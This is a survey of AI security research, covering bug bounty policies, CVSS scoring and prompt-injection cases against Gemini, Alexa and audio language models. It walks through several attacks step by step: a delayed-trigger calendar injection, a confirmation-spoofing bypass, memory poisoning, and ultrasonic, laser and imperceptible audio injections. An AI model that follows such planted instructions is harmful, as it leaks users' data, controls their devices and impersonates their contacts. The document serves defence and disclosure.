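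All five assistants in the contest ran on a coding model with 8 billion weights that Amazon had built for the contest, not on Nova, although CyberScoop describes some of the findings as trade-offs within Nova. Amazon didn't use an open model because the attackers would soon have recognised it and studied its weights. Nova is a different model with different protections, so the success rates can't show precisely how often the same attacks would succeed against it. The methods are more likely to work on Nova. Gradual escalation exploits how assistants handle a conversation, and Amazon can easily test it on Nova. The attackers always played the user, so the contest provides no evidence about instructions hidden in somebody else's email.

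For 2026, Amazon had the teams customise Nova itself through Nova Forge, according to the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*. The teams build agents that plan, write and check changes across whole software projects, and the attackers look for weaknesses in the applications these agents produce. Customising Nova this way is much closer to what a Forge customer does, although the results will still apply to the teams' variants rather than the Nova that Amazon sells. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six rounds from March to August, a final in September and the announcement of winners in October.

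### Which flaws earn a reward

Google launched a separate bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025; it had previously handled them under a programme for abuse. Its Chrome bounty now also has categories for AI features, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. According to heise, Google paid $890,000 for reports of AI flaws in 2025, out of $17.1 million for flaws of all kinds.

News reports seem to disagree about whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injections among the flaws covered. Both can be right if Google pays for what an injection causes rather than the injection itself. The most serious of the program's eight categories is for attacks that change a victim's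 account or data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that the interaction with the model must be an integral part of the flaw. An injection that makes Gemini delete someone's files would qualify, but one that only changes the tone of its replies would not.

Other developers also distinguish security flaws from bad answers, but some pay for certain jailbreaks through special schemes. The table shows the rules as of late 2025, and companies revise them often.

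| Programme | Does a jailbreak qualify by itself? | What mainly sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, public devices bounty | No | Harm to accounts, data or devices |
| Amazon, private Nova bounty | Yes, if it has security impact or helps with weapons or cyberattacks | A range of $200 to $25,000, with no public scale |
| Google, AI bounty | No | Type of harm, product, and quality and novelty of the report |
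| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | No | Harm to another user, and whether the victim has to do anything |
| OpenAI | Not in its security bounty, but yes in separate biology contests | Severity; in the contests, a fixed prize for a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, invitation-only safety bounty | Yes, for jailbreaks related to weapons | How many forbidden questions one jailbreak unlocks |

A "universal" jailbreak in these schemes is one that gets a single model to answer many forbidden questions. It doesn't have to work on any other company's model, so the biggest prizes don't specifically reward finding a flaw that several developers share.

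None of these companies published a scale on which the reward rises with the number of customers affected. Google comes fairly close by paying more for flaws in Search, the Gemini app and its main office software than in smaller products such as AI Studio, a tool for developers. But that ranking is based on a product's importance to Google, not the number of other products that people build with it. Under Amazon's rules for devices, the severity of some flaws depends on "impact, ease and issue radius". The rules don't define "issue radius", which sounds like blast radius.

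A bounty based on the number of affected customers would be hard to set accurately. Amazon can count the accounts that call a Nova model, but it can't easily see which of them have connected the model to email or given it permission to delete files. Researchers can't see this either, and they would have an incentive to overestimate the number.

### Scoring one flaw

Many bounty programmes rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an association of security teams. It long predates chatbots, but people also apply it to flaws in AI products. Suppose an email with hidden instructions makes the dental practice's booking assistant send patient records to a stranger and change a few appointments. CVSS version 3.1, still widely used, assigns a number to the answer to each of its questions about the flaw.

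The attacker can act over the internet (0.85), faces no special obstacles (0.77), needs no account at the practice (0.85) and doesn't need any employee to do anything (0.85). The exploitability score is a fixed constant times these four numbers:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The impact score depends on what the attacker gains. The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56), the unauthorised changes are minor (0.22), and the assistant keeps running (0):

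6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0)] = 4.22

The sum is 8.1 before rounding, and CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 8.2 out of 10, or "high".

Assessors can disagree about a case like this. If a receptionist must first ask the assistant to summarise the inbox, one assessor may call this a necessary action by the victim, which lowers the score to 7.1. Another may consider it a normal use of the assistant and leave the score at 8.2. The formula also has only two settings for difficulty. Choosing the harder one lowers the score to 6.5, but assessors cannot record whether an injection works 3% or 60% of the time.

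The CVSS formula also leaves out the number of practices that use the assistant, so the flaw scores 8.2 whether it affects one dentist or a thousand. If an attacker tries each practice once, an injection that works half the time against a single practice has an expected 0.5 victims, while one that works 1% of the time against 1,000 practices has an expected 10. CVSS would probably rate the first at least as high. That is reasonable for a dentist deciding how urgently to fix their own system, which is closer to what the score is for, but it is a poor guide for a supplier deciding which flaw in a shared component to fix first.

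Amazon's device rules rate the disclosure of personal or health data as high to critical, so the same flaw in Alexa would get a similar rating. The rules wouldn't cover the dentist's assistant, because they exclude testing AWS customers' systems. Testing it would require the dentist's permission, and few small practices have considered whether they would give it.

### Reporting a flaw to more than one company

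A researcher who finds an email that makes Alexa+ leak its owner's data might reasonably suspect that the same text works on Google's Gemini, since many attacks in the 2026 injection competition worked on several developers' models. Google would want to know, but under the rules of Amazon's device bounty, the researcher agrees not to share details of the finding with anyone, publicly or privately, without Amazon's consent. Amazon must also receive the report first, and a researcher who has already told another company may lose the reward.

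The researcher's legal protection also covers only Amazon's own technology. Amazon promises not to sue people who follow its rules in good faith, and it treats their work as authorised under the main US anti-hacking law. But it says it can't authorise tests of third-party technology, even when it is inside an Amazon product. Because Alexa+ uses Claude as well as Nova, a tester could be attacking Anthropic's model without knowing it, and Amazon's promise might not cover that.

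Amazon could pass the warning on itself. It says in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it shares information about threats with other providers and government agencies and invests in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder and the affected companies agree on when to publish. But a company may hesitate to tell a competitor about an embarrassing flaw, and nobody outside would know if it kept the flaw to itself.

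*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that researchers report AI flaws on a standard form that includes the system and version, how to reproduce the problem, which policy it violates and who might be affected. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, including harmful behaviour that isn't a conventional security hole, and would promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. A coordinating centre would pass each report to all the developers and other companies whose systems might have the same flaw.

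A standard form would be useful even for a flaw in one model, because a single screenshot is weak evidence about a system whose answers vary. If a researcher reports that an attack worked in 3 of 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. With 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range is roughly 27% to 33%. Developers could also compare reports more easily if everyone gave the number of attempts.

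The coordinating centre is the most important part of the proposal for shared flaws, and probably the hardest to get right. With ordinary software, a centre can ask everyone to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. But a model that follows hidden instructions may never be completely fixed, and developers who retrain their models will finish at different times. Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each company has a 1% chance of leaking a working attack, telling 50 gives about a 39% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Telling only the five largest developers lowers this to about 5%, but leaves out the small firms that may need the warning most.

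A centre could reduce this problem by sending the attack itself only to developers, who need it to test their models, and telling users like the dentist just that the assistant shouldn't read email this week. That advice would give attackers a hint, but it would reveal much less than the full text of the attack.

Such a centre matters more when no single company can repair everything, as with an attack that works on six developers' models or a flaw in serving software such as vLLM. When researchers took over Gemini through calendar invitations, Google could repair everything itself, so there was less need for a centre.

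### Who gets to test

Companies have good reasons to choose who tests their products, and the recent rise in AI-generated bug reports is another. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, reported that Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of which Google said were invalid. Google had warned in March about reports of bugs that AI had made up. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after a similar rise, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

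Bad reports take up staff time because somebody has to check them. If 1,000 reports arrive, each takes two hours to check and 5% are real, a company needs about one employee's working year to find 50 flaws. Inviting 50 researchers with good records would probably uncover fewer real flaws, but with much less checking time for each. Even before the surge in reports, most submissions to Google's open-source programme earned no reward. According to heise, the programme gave 62 rewards for 192 reports in 2025.

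Secrecy is also easier to defend for some AI flaws than for ordinary ones. A researcher who proves that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent now has the explanation, so a company may reasonably want to know who the researcher is before testing starts. Bounties for jailbreaks are difficult to administer as well, since two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness, and it isn't obvious whether the second finder deserves a reward. Google said in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it would give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to recognise duplicates and classify the harm.

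Longpre and colleagues reply that a company shouldn't be the only one deciding who examines its products. Invited testers may avoid criticism that could keep them from being invited again, and confidentiality agreements can keep the public from learning about unfixed flaws. Companies also tend to invite the kinds of experts they already know. A nurse or a speaker of a less common language might notice problems that these experts wouldn't think to look for.

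The injection competition offers some evidence for the critics. One of its 464 participants wrote a set of near-identical attacks that worked on nine models. If a company had picked 50 participants at random, it would have had an 11% chance of including that person. Companies don't choose at random, and a good record of past findings might have led them to this participant. But a record only helps companies find people who have already had a chance to build one, and many researchers get that chance through open programmes.

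An open programme could also automate some of the sorting. When someone submits an attack on a model, the company can run it 100 times on a test copy and set the report aside if the attack never works. This uses computing time instead of two hours of an employee's day, and it would usually filter out bugs that an AI made up. Employees would still have to judge whether a working attack could hurt anyone.

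## Calendar invitations that took over Google's Gemini assistant

In February 2025, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair told Google, through its bug bounty, that a meeting invitation could make the Gemini assistant open the windows in someone's home. They published their work that August, after Google had responded with fixes. The work includes a method for scoring how dangerous each attack is, which is useful to a company with more reports than it can handle at once.

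### From an invitation to an open window

Gemini has a coordinating model that interprets the user's request and starts whichever specialised agent it needs. One agent reads the calendar, another controls appliances through Google Home, and a "utilities" agent opens apps and web pages on Android phones. To contain attacks, Google let only the coordinating model start another agent, and passed it only each agent's final output, not everything the agent had read. A calendar agent hijacked by a malicious event should therefore have had no way to control the windows.

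But a calendar agent has to pass on the titles of events, and anyone who can send an invitation can choose a title. The attack used this in five steps:

1. The attacker sends an invitation whose title contains instructions for Gemini. This requires only the victim's email address.
2. Google Calendar adds the event, if the victim's settings accept invitations from everyone.
3. The victim asks Gemini what is on this week. The coordinating model starts the calendar agent, which returns the titles, including the attacker's.
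4. The instructions are now part of the coordinating model's conversation. They tell it to do nothing yet, and to open the window when the user next says something like "thanks".
5. The victim thanks Gemini. The coordinating model starts the Google Home agent, which opens the window.

Google's protections stopped a malicious event from immediately starting an unrelated agent. The delay got around this restriction. Gemini waited for the victim's next message, and the coordinating model then started the agent itself, which the rule about who may start an agent allowed. In *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), Yair, of the security company SafeBreach, credits the trick to Johann Rehberger, who had published it earlier.

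The same approach worked with other appliances and apps. The researchers switched on a boiler and the lights, and made a phone open Zoom and stream the victim's camera into the attacker's meeting. They also stole information by using hidden text to make Gemini add the titles of the victim's meetings to a web address. When the phone opened the address, the attacker's server received the titles. A version sent by email leaked the subject line of another message.

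The victim doesn't have to click on a strange link or ignore a warning. Most people who use an assistant for their calendar often ask it about their meetings, and many thank it. Accepting invitations only from known senders would help, but Google warns that this setting can reveal to other people that they aren't in the user's contacts.

The researchers list 14 attack scenarios but didn't demonstrate all of them. The attacks involving the windows, the boiler and the video call worked in real tests. The most alarming scenario, a worm that would email itself to each victim's contacts, is a projection from the email leak. The researchers inferred that phishing was possible from a test in which Gemini recommended an investment, and they relied on an earlier demonstration by others for lasting disinformation.

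### Scoring the attacks

The researchers compared the scenarios using a method adapted from car security. They scored six factors from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks, and averaged the scores. They then scored the factors again, assuming Google had adopted a set of protections they recommended.

| Factor | Invitation attack | Score | With the recommended protections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
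| Equipment | An ordinary laptop | 3 | A cluster of AI chips | 1 |
| Expertise | A graduate's technical skills | 2 | Deep knowledge of AI | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 3 | Unlimited | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 | Details of Google's protections | 0 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 | Several months | 0 |
| User interaction | A common request | 2 | A common request | 2 |
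| Average | "Very likely" | 2.5 | "Unlikely" | 1.2 |

Impact has four parts (safety, privacy, money and disruption), and the overall score is the worst of the four. Opening a window has a severe effect on safety, because a burglar could climb in, and a critical effect on privacy, because somebody could photograph the resident at home, so its impact is critical. Switching on the boiler has a moderate effect on safety and smaller effects on the other three, so its impact is moderate.

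The researchers then use a grid to combine likelihood and impact. They rate both attacks very likely, which makes the window a critical risk and the boiler a high one. Across all 14 scenarios, they rated four risks critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. They report that 73% of the threats were high to critical. Ten out of 14 is 71%, so they may have counted the video call twice, once for the invitation and once for a version sent by email, which would give 11 out of 15, or 73%.

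The label "very likely" is easy to misread, because the factors measure how easy an attack is, not how many people would want to carry it out. A burglar who uses this attack has to know the victim's email address and home address, and that the windows have motors, so most burglars would probably find it simpler to break in by force.

Averaging also lets several easy factors outweigh one serious obstacle. An attack that needs a secret nobody outside Google knows would score 0 for knowledge. If it scores 3 on everything else, its average is again 2.5, which counts as very likely.

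The researchers estimated that their recommended protections would lower six risks to medium, four to low and four to very low. All of the improvement comes from the likelihood score, since an attacker who got through could still open the window. The estimate depends on their untested judgement that a new attack would take months of work and a cluster of chips. It also applies only to their own list of protections, which differs from what Google installed.

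### Counting the victims

The researchers point out that attacking more people takes almost no extra effort, because the attacker only has to send the same invitation to more addresses. But their method scores the harm to one user. None of its six likelihood factors or four kinds of impact measures how many users an attack could reach, and CVSS doesn't measure this either.

Accounting for the number of exposed users can change how the risks rank. In the table below, a hypothetical assistant has 100 million users, and every attack is equally easy. The numbers of exposed users and the harm points are invented.

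| Attack | Researchers' rating | Users exposed | Harm per user | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | Critical | 100,000 | 100 | 10 million |
| Leaking meeting titles | Very high | 30 million | 10 | 300 million |
| Spam | Medium | 100 million | 1 | 100 million |

Here opening a window drops from first place to last, because few homes have windows that an assistant can open. To tie with the meeting leak, it would have to be 300 times as harmful per person, instead of ten times. Someone who thinks a break-in is that much worse than leaked meetings could defend the original order, but they would have to state that comparison openly.

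The two kinds of attack also scale differently. An attacker can read a million people's meeting titles remotely, but has to visit each home to burgle it. The risk from the window attack therefore depends more on the number of homes near the attacker than on the number of users. This makes the theft of emails and meetings look more urgent than the method suggests, and the most dramatic demonstrations somewhat less urgent.

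The order matters more when each attack needs its own repair than for a block on delayed triggers, which would protect the windows, the boiler and the camera together. After adding that block, a company with time for only one more repair could use the totals to choose between, say, a PIN for windows and a check on web addresses. Google is well placed to estimate the totals, since it can probably count how many accounts have connected windows or a calendar.

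### What Google changed

In *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025), Google thanks the three researchers and describes five layers of protection that act at different points in an attack. Classifiers (models trained to spot malicious instructions) scan emails and files and remove harmful content before Gemini uses it. Reminders placed around the remaining content tell Gemini to stick to the user's task. If an instruction still gets through, Gemini may have to ask the user before taking a risky action, such as deleting an event. Gemini also removes suspicious links from its answers, which makes it harder to smuggle data out in a web address. The fifth layer notifies the user when Google has stopped an attack.

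In response to the invitation attacks, Google said it had extended its confirmation requests to actions that control devices or cross from one app to another. It tested the fixes by rerunning the researchers' original prompts and many variations.

Google can change some of these layers faster than others. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google can update rules about links, confirmations and sequences of tools by changing a configuration file, and can block a particular attack while it retrains its classifiers, which takes longer. Staff catalogue each new attack, whether it came from Google's own testers, the bounty or a public report. They then generate variants, use some for training and keep others for testing.

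Google measures a protection by running simulated attacks against products such as Gmail and Docs with the protection on and then off. This is better evidence than a test of the model alone because it includes the other layers. But Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each protection helps. He writes that indirect injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

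### How Google attacks its own model

Google has published figures for the model on its own. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses to attack Gemini. People found the first successful injections by hand, but searching by hand was too slow for models that change so often. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the automated attacks as constant.

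Each test begins with an invented conversation between a user and Gemini that includes private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar event that contains the attack. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses a tool to send the correct information to the attacker. In the calendar version, Gemini leaks the information by writing it into the description of an event that the attacker has shared.

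The same attack text has to work across many conversations that the attacking program hasn't seen. Shi and colleagues made 2,000 conversations for each setting and measured success on 500 they had kept back. They used three programs to write the attacks:

- Tree search has a model write many variants and develops the most promising ones.
- Actor-critic has one model write attacks while another suggests improvements.
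- Beam search adds random tokens to a simple request and keeps those that make success more likely.

In every setting, at least one program succeeded in more than 70% of conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 without protections. A highly successful attack could cost less than $10 to produce.

The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks, each paired with an answer that did what the user had asked. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, to check whether what the model learned would carry over to a tool left out of training. The results below are for attacks that targeted passport numbers.

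| Attacking program | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% in percentage points, from an 89% success rate to 42%. But an attacker would choose the best program, not an average one, and the best attack on the calendar still worked 94.6% of the time. The training carried over well to the calendar for strings of random tokens, but hardly at all for the best attacks in ordinary language.

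Part of the reason may be that Gemini 2.5 is more capable, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's instructions. Shi and colleagues had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and saw no improvement in security to match the improvement in general ability.

When the team added a warning after the calendar event telling Gemini not to reveal private information, the best attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But such a warning could also stop Gemini from sharing private information when the user wants it to, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent.

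The team also tested Gemini 2.5 with attacks developed on Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on the older model to 18% on the newer one. Attack programs that could adapt to Gemini 2.5 did much better, and Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had used only the old attacks.

The success rate in these tests also estimates the share of users an attack would affect, because one text has to work in many people's conversations. The researchers' risk method leaves this out. If a million people asked Gemini to summarise the same poisoned event, a rate of 94.6% would mean 946,000 victims, and a rate of 6.2% would mean 62,000. The real numbers would be lower, since the finished product has other protections and Google might notice a million copies of one invitation.

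The published tests don't cover the invitation attack, though. They require Gemini to make a single harmful tool call straight after reading the attacker's text, whereas the invitation attack takes effect only after the user sends another message. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated only single-turn attacks, and that the warning and the classifiers may work less well against more complicated ones.

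### Messages that brought the attacks back

On August 17, 2025, the same month the invitation research came out, Yair reported to Google that he had bypassed the fixes. Google confirmed on November 14 that it had fixed the new problem, and SafeBreach published the details on June 3, 2026.

Another attack used phone notifications. Gemini on Android can read out a user's notifications, so anyone who could send the user a WhatsApp, Slack or text message could feed text to the assistant. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the victim didn't need to have a malicious app installed.

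Google's fix had blocked the original trick. When Yair hid an instruction to open the window after the user next said "yes" or "thanks", Gemini always refused. But if Gemini asked whether to open the window and the user said yes, the window opened. Yair inferred that Google's check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last message to see whether the reply made sense as permission.

He therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a way the user wouldn't notice. The request could be in a language the user didn't speak, or appear on the screen without Gemini reading it aloud. Gemini then asked a harmless question aloud. When the user said yes to that question, the check treated the answer as permission to open the window.

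Voice makes this attack easier because Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question, and a driver who answers is unlikely to look at the screen. The attacker doesn't have to play a hidden sound to the assistant, as in some attacks on Alexa, because the message contains the instructions as text.

The new method restored almost everything the invitations had done, including control of appliances and the video call. For the video call, Yair also had to get past a web address check that Google had added. He used a trusted address that forwarded the phone to Zoom, and he simulated the forwarding on a test phone so that no live website was involved.

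Yair also achieved two lasting effects that his team's earlier attacks had not. He got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory, and to schedule a task that read out the user's recent messages every evening. This memory is tied to the user's Google account, so a message sent to the user's phone could change what Gemini did later on a tablet or smart speaker.

The attack could also make Gemini invent a message from somebody the victim knew. Gemini could take a real name from the waiting notifications, so the attacker didn't need to know any of the victim's contacts. The attacker could therefore send the same message to many people and impersonate a different friend or manager on each phone. A victim who heard Gemini read out a request from their manager would have little reason to doubt it.

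TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no evidence of criminals using the attack, and that Google fixed the flaw on its own servers. Users therefore didn't have to install anything, but the fix came 89 days after Yair reported the flaw, and until then everyone with the feature was exposed. According to The Hacker News, SafeBreach lists no CVE (a number in the public catalogue of software flaws) for it, so a company that tracks risks through that catalogue could have missed it.

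### What the new attack says about the old repairs

The earlier repairs stopped the attack that the researchers had reported but didn't fix its cause, which was that Gemini read strangers' text in the same conversation as its user's requests. Shi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Gemini 2.5, which resisted old attacks but was vulnerable to new ones. Google sensibly reran the original prompts, but this could show only that those prompts and similar ones no longer worked, and Yair had changed the method.

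The new attack also exposed a weakness in asking users for confirmation, which protects them only if they know what they are agreeing to. Here the attacker could write the question. An ordinary program outside the model could instead always read aloud a fixed question, such as "Open the bedroom window?", in the user's own language. This would be much harder to fake, although people who hear such questions all day may start saying yes without listening.

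The researchers' estimate of the remaining risk now looks too optimistic for Google's actual protections. They assumed that an attacker would need a cluster of chips and detailed knowledge of the defences, but Yair worked out what he needed by trial and error. If the scores for equipment and knowledge return to their original values and the other four stay the same, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.8 (11 ÷ 6). That is closer to the 2.2 that the researchers gave phishing, which they called "likely", than to the 1.2 they gave the protected system, which they called "unlikely".

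The low score for expertise may still be right, because Yair isn't a typical attacker. He had helped find the original flaw and leads a research team. The estimate also assumed the full set of recommended protections. One of these would run each request twice, with and without the outside content, and ask the user to confirm if the results differed. Google hasn't said that it uses this protection, and Yair's result doesn't show whether it would have stopped him.

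Google's November fix was an improved content classifier, the same kind of protection it had described in June. It may work for longer, but the classifier still has to recognise each new way of disguising an instruction. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported that the security company Miggo had found another calendar attack, since fixed, that hid its instructions in an event's description. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reported that the attack made Gemini create a new event containing summaries of the victim's private meetings. Google's own testers had used a similar route in May 2025, when their most successful attack made Gemini 2.5 write a passport number into a calendar event 94.6% of the time.

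## Attacks on Alexa and other voice assistants through sound

Yair's attacks on Gemini arrived as text, even when the victim was talking to the phone. A smart speaker also takes instructions from whatever its microphone picks up, including a visitor, a television or a recording. Researchers have found several ways to exploit this, though most need someone or something close to the speaker.

### What a voice interface changes

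A smart speaker has to work for a whole family and its guests, so it usually responds to anybody who says its wake word, such as "Alexa". *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) found that Amazon's and Google's speakers didn't try to recognise individual voices by default. When this feature was turned on, they refused purchases by an unfamiliar voice but would still unlock a door for it, probably because only a purchase has to be charged to someone's account.

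Phones check for their owner's voice, but Sugawara and colleagues found that Apple's and Google's assistants checked the voice only on the wake word. They trained four phones and tablets on one woman's voice, and for each device they found a ready-made synthetic voice that passed the check.

A speaker without a screen has to ask for confirmation aloud, so an attacker who can speak to it can also say yes. A spoken PIN is safer, but people nearby can overhear it, and it needs a limit on wrong guesses. Sugawara and colleagues had a computer read PINs to a Google Home connected to an August smart lock, which did not limit wrong guesses. Each guess took about 13 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 36 hours. Alexa allowed three wrong guesses before it required the phone app. Three guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeed 0.03% of the time, but many people choose PINs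 that are easier to guess.

### Ultrasound and lasers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, controlled assistants with sounds too high for people to hear. A voice recorder should filter out such sounds, but its microphone slightly distorts them first. Suppose m is the voice command, and the attacker uses it to vary the loudness of an ultrasonic tone. The microphone then receives (1 + m)cos(ωt), where ω sets the tone's pitch. The distortion adds a little of the square of this signal:

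(1 + m)²cos²(ωt) = ½ + m + ½m² + ultrasound

The filter removes the ultrasound but lets the command m through, along with some distortion (½m²). The assistant then treats m as ordinary speech.

The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 device models tested, including an Echo 165 cm away. Noise made it much less reliable. On an Apple Watch, a command to turn on airplane mode always worked in simulated office noise, but only 30% of the time in street noise. A portable version, built from a phone and less than $3 of extra parts, worked from up to 27 cm away.

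The lasting fix is a microphone that ignores ultrasound, which Amazon can't add to old speakers through a software update. Software that detects the attack might help. Zhang and colleagues trained a program that correctly classified all 14 of its test recordings, but that is a very small sample.

In November 2019, Sugawara and colleagues showed that a laser could give commands to voice assistants in place of sound. A microphone responds to changes in a laser's brightness as if they were changes in air pressure, partly because the light creates a current in the microphone's chip. The researchers gave commands to 17 devices this way. With a laser as weak as an ordinary pointer, they controlled a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres away, the length of their corridor. They also controlled a Google Home through a closed window from a bell tower 75 metres away.

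The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and careful aim, so moving the speaker away from the window would stop most attempts. In Dark Reading's *Alexa, Disarm the Victim's Home Security System*, one of the researchers said that a microphone cover on newer devices made the attack harder, but she didn't know whether it was a response to their work. She also said that Amazon had blocked repeated PIN guessing, although the paper had found a limit already in place. Slides from the 2020 Black Hat talk *Light Commands* list further protections but describe some apps and services for smart devices as "still vulnerable". The researchers' website, Light Commands, reported no sign that anyone had used the attack maliciously.

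### Lookalike skills and an Echo that commanded itself

Alexa's skills are apps, many of them from other companies, that users open by saying their names. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018), researchers registered five test skills with Amazon and one with Google to see whether lookalike names would pass the companies' checks. One attack used a rule that favoured the longest matching name. If an attacker registered a skill called "cat facts please", a user who asked for "cat facts" and added "please" could open the attacker's skill instead. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019), a review of the field, reports that the researchers hijacked more than half of five sampled skills. A malicious skill could also pretend to close and keep listening.

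A fake skill in Amazon's store could reach many homes without an attacker going near them. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) cites a study of more than 90,000 skills that found no systematic use of lookalike names. Esposito and colleagues still considered such names a workable way to get a malicious skill opened.

Researchers found that an Echo Dot would obey recorded commands played through its own speaker. An attacker could pair a phone with the Echo over Bluetooth in about 25 seconds, or get people to open a radio skill that streamed the commands. The Echo normally lowered its volume after the wake word, which disrupted longer commands, but a second flaw kept the volume up. Using both flaws, the researchers turned off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, called the right phone number in 11 of 15, and bought something in all five, though one purchase was the wrong item.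 If Alexa asked for confirmation, the attacker could play a recorded "yes" about six seconds later.

They also ran a fake skill that passed users' requests to the real Alexa and read out the replies. In three households, it intercepted all 41 requests. People noticed the slow replies but blamed a bug, and only one restarted the device.

The recorded commands were much less discreet, since everyone in the room could hear them. The success rates come only from tests over Bluetooth, because radio skills were available only in the United States. They are therefore weak evidence about the radio route, which could have reached many homes at once.

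Amazon rated the report as medium severity, while INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), an entry in a Spanish government-backed database, gives the attack a CVSS score of 9.8, or critical. That score assumes the victim doesn't have to do anything. It would drop to 8.8 if it accounted for the victim having to open a malicious skill.

In November 2021, Amazon had not fixed any of the flaws but aimed to do so in December. *Alexa vs. Alexa*, a University of Calgary course blog post, says Amazon later made the Echo resistant to commands played by radio. The post is weak evidence for this repair, the most important one, but it is consistent with *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* (Loynds, 2026), which says most known attacks need physical access or rely on flaws Amazon has fixed.

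### When a model takes in sound directly

A traditional voice assistant transcribes speech and matches the text to a fixed set of actions, such as turning off a lamp. A sentence from a podcast usually matches none of them. If the assistant passes its transcript to a language model, the model may treat almost any sentence as an instruction. Some newer models skip the transcript and convert sound directly into tokens or other numbers that the language model can use. This makes replies faster and preserves details such as tone of voice.

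It also lets attackers change a recording in ways that affect the model without adding any words a person could hear, so a filter that checks transcripts may find nothing wrong.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested attacks hidden in audio on 13 openly available models. In their scenario, an attacker alters a recording, such as a meeting or a song, and a user then asks a model about it. A program adjusts a 15-second clip until the model begins its answer with a sentence the attacker chose, and the model then tends to act on that sentence. The changes resemble the natural echo of a room.

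The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the researchers prepared each clip with 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. They also adjusted the clips to make the model give more weight to the sound and less to the request. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the misbehaviour. SpeechGPT was harder to attack, probably because it represents all sound with only 1,000 different tokens, which leaves less room for subtle changes.

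The researchers then sent clips to three commercial voice models, one offered by Microsoft and two by Mistral. The table shows how often each attack worked.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral's Voxtral Mini | Mistral's Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming it can't hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Repeating false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
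| Giving the user a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a strange persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For the first two, the researchers had prepared the clips on openly available versions. For Voxtral Small, they reused clips made for Voxtral Mini. The two Mistral models use different language models but share the part that processes sound, which may explain why many of the attacks transferred.

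The rates somewhat overstate an attacker's chances, because Chen and colleagues sent only clips that had already worked on their own copies. They also sent the clips as files. A clip played through a loudspeaker would pick up noise and echoes from the room, and they didn't test whether it would still work on a smart speaker.

Simple defences did poorly. When asked to check its own answers for signs of an attack, Voxtral Mini caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. If one recording in 1,000 contained an attack, more than 99% of its warnings would be false alarms. Another defence, which examined which parts of the input the model gave most weight to, caught 93% of attacks, but this fell to 69% when the attacker adapted.

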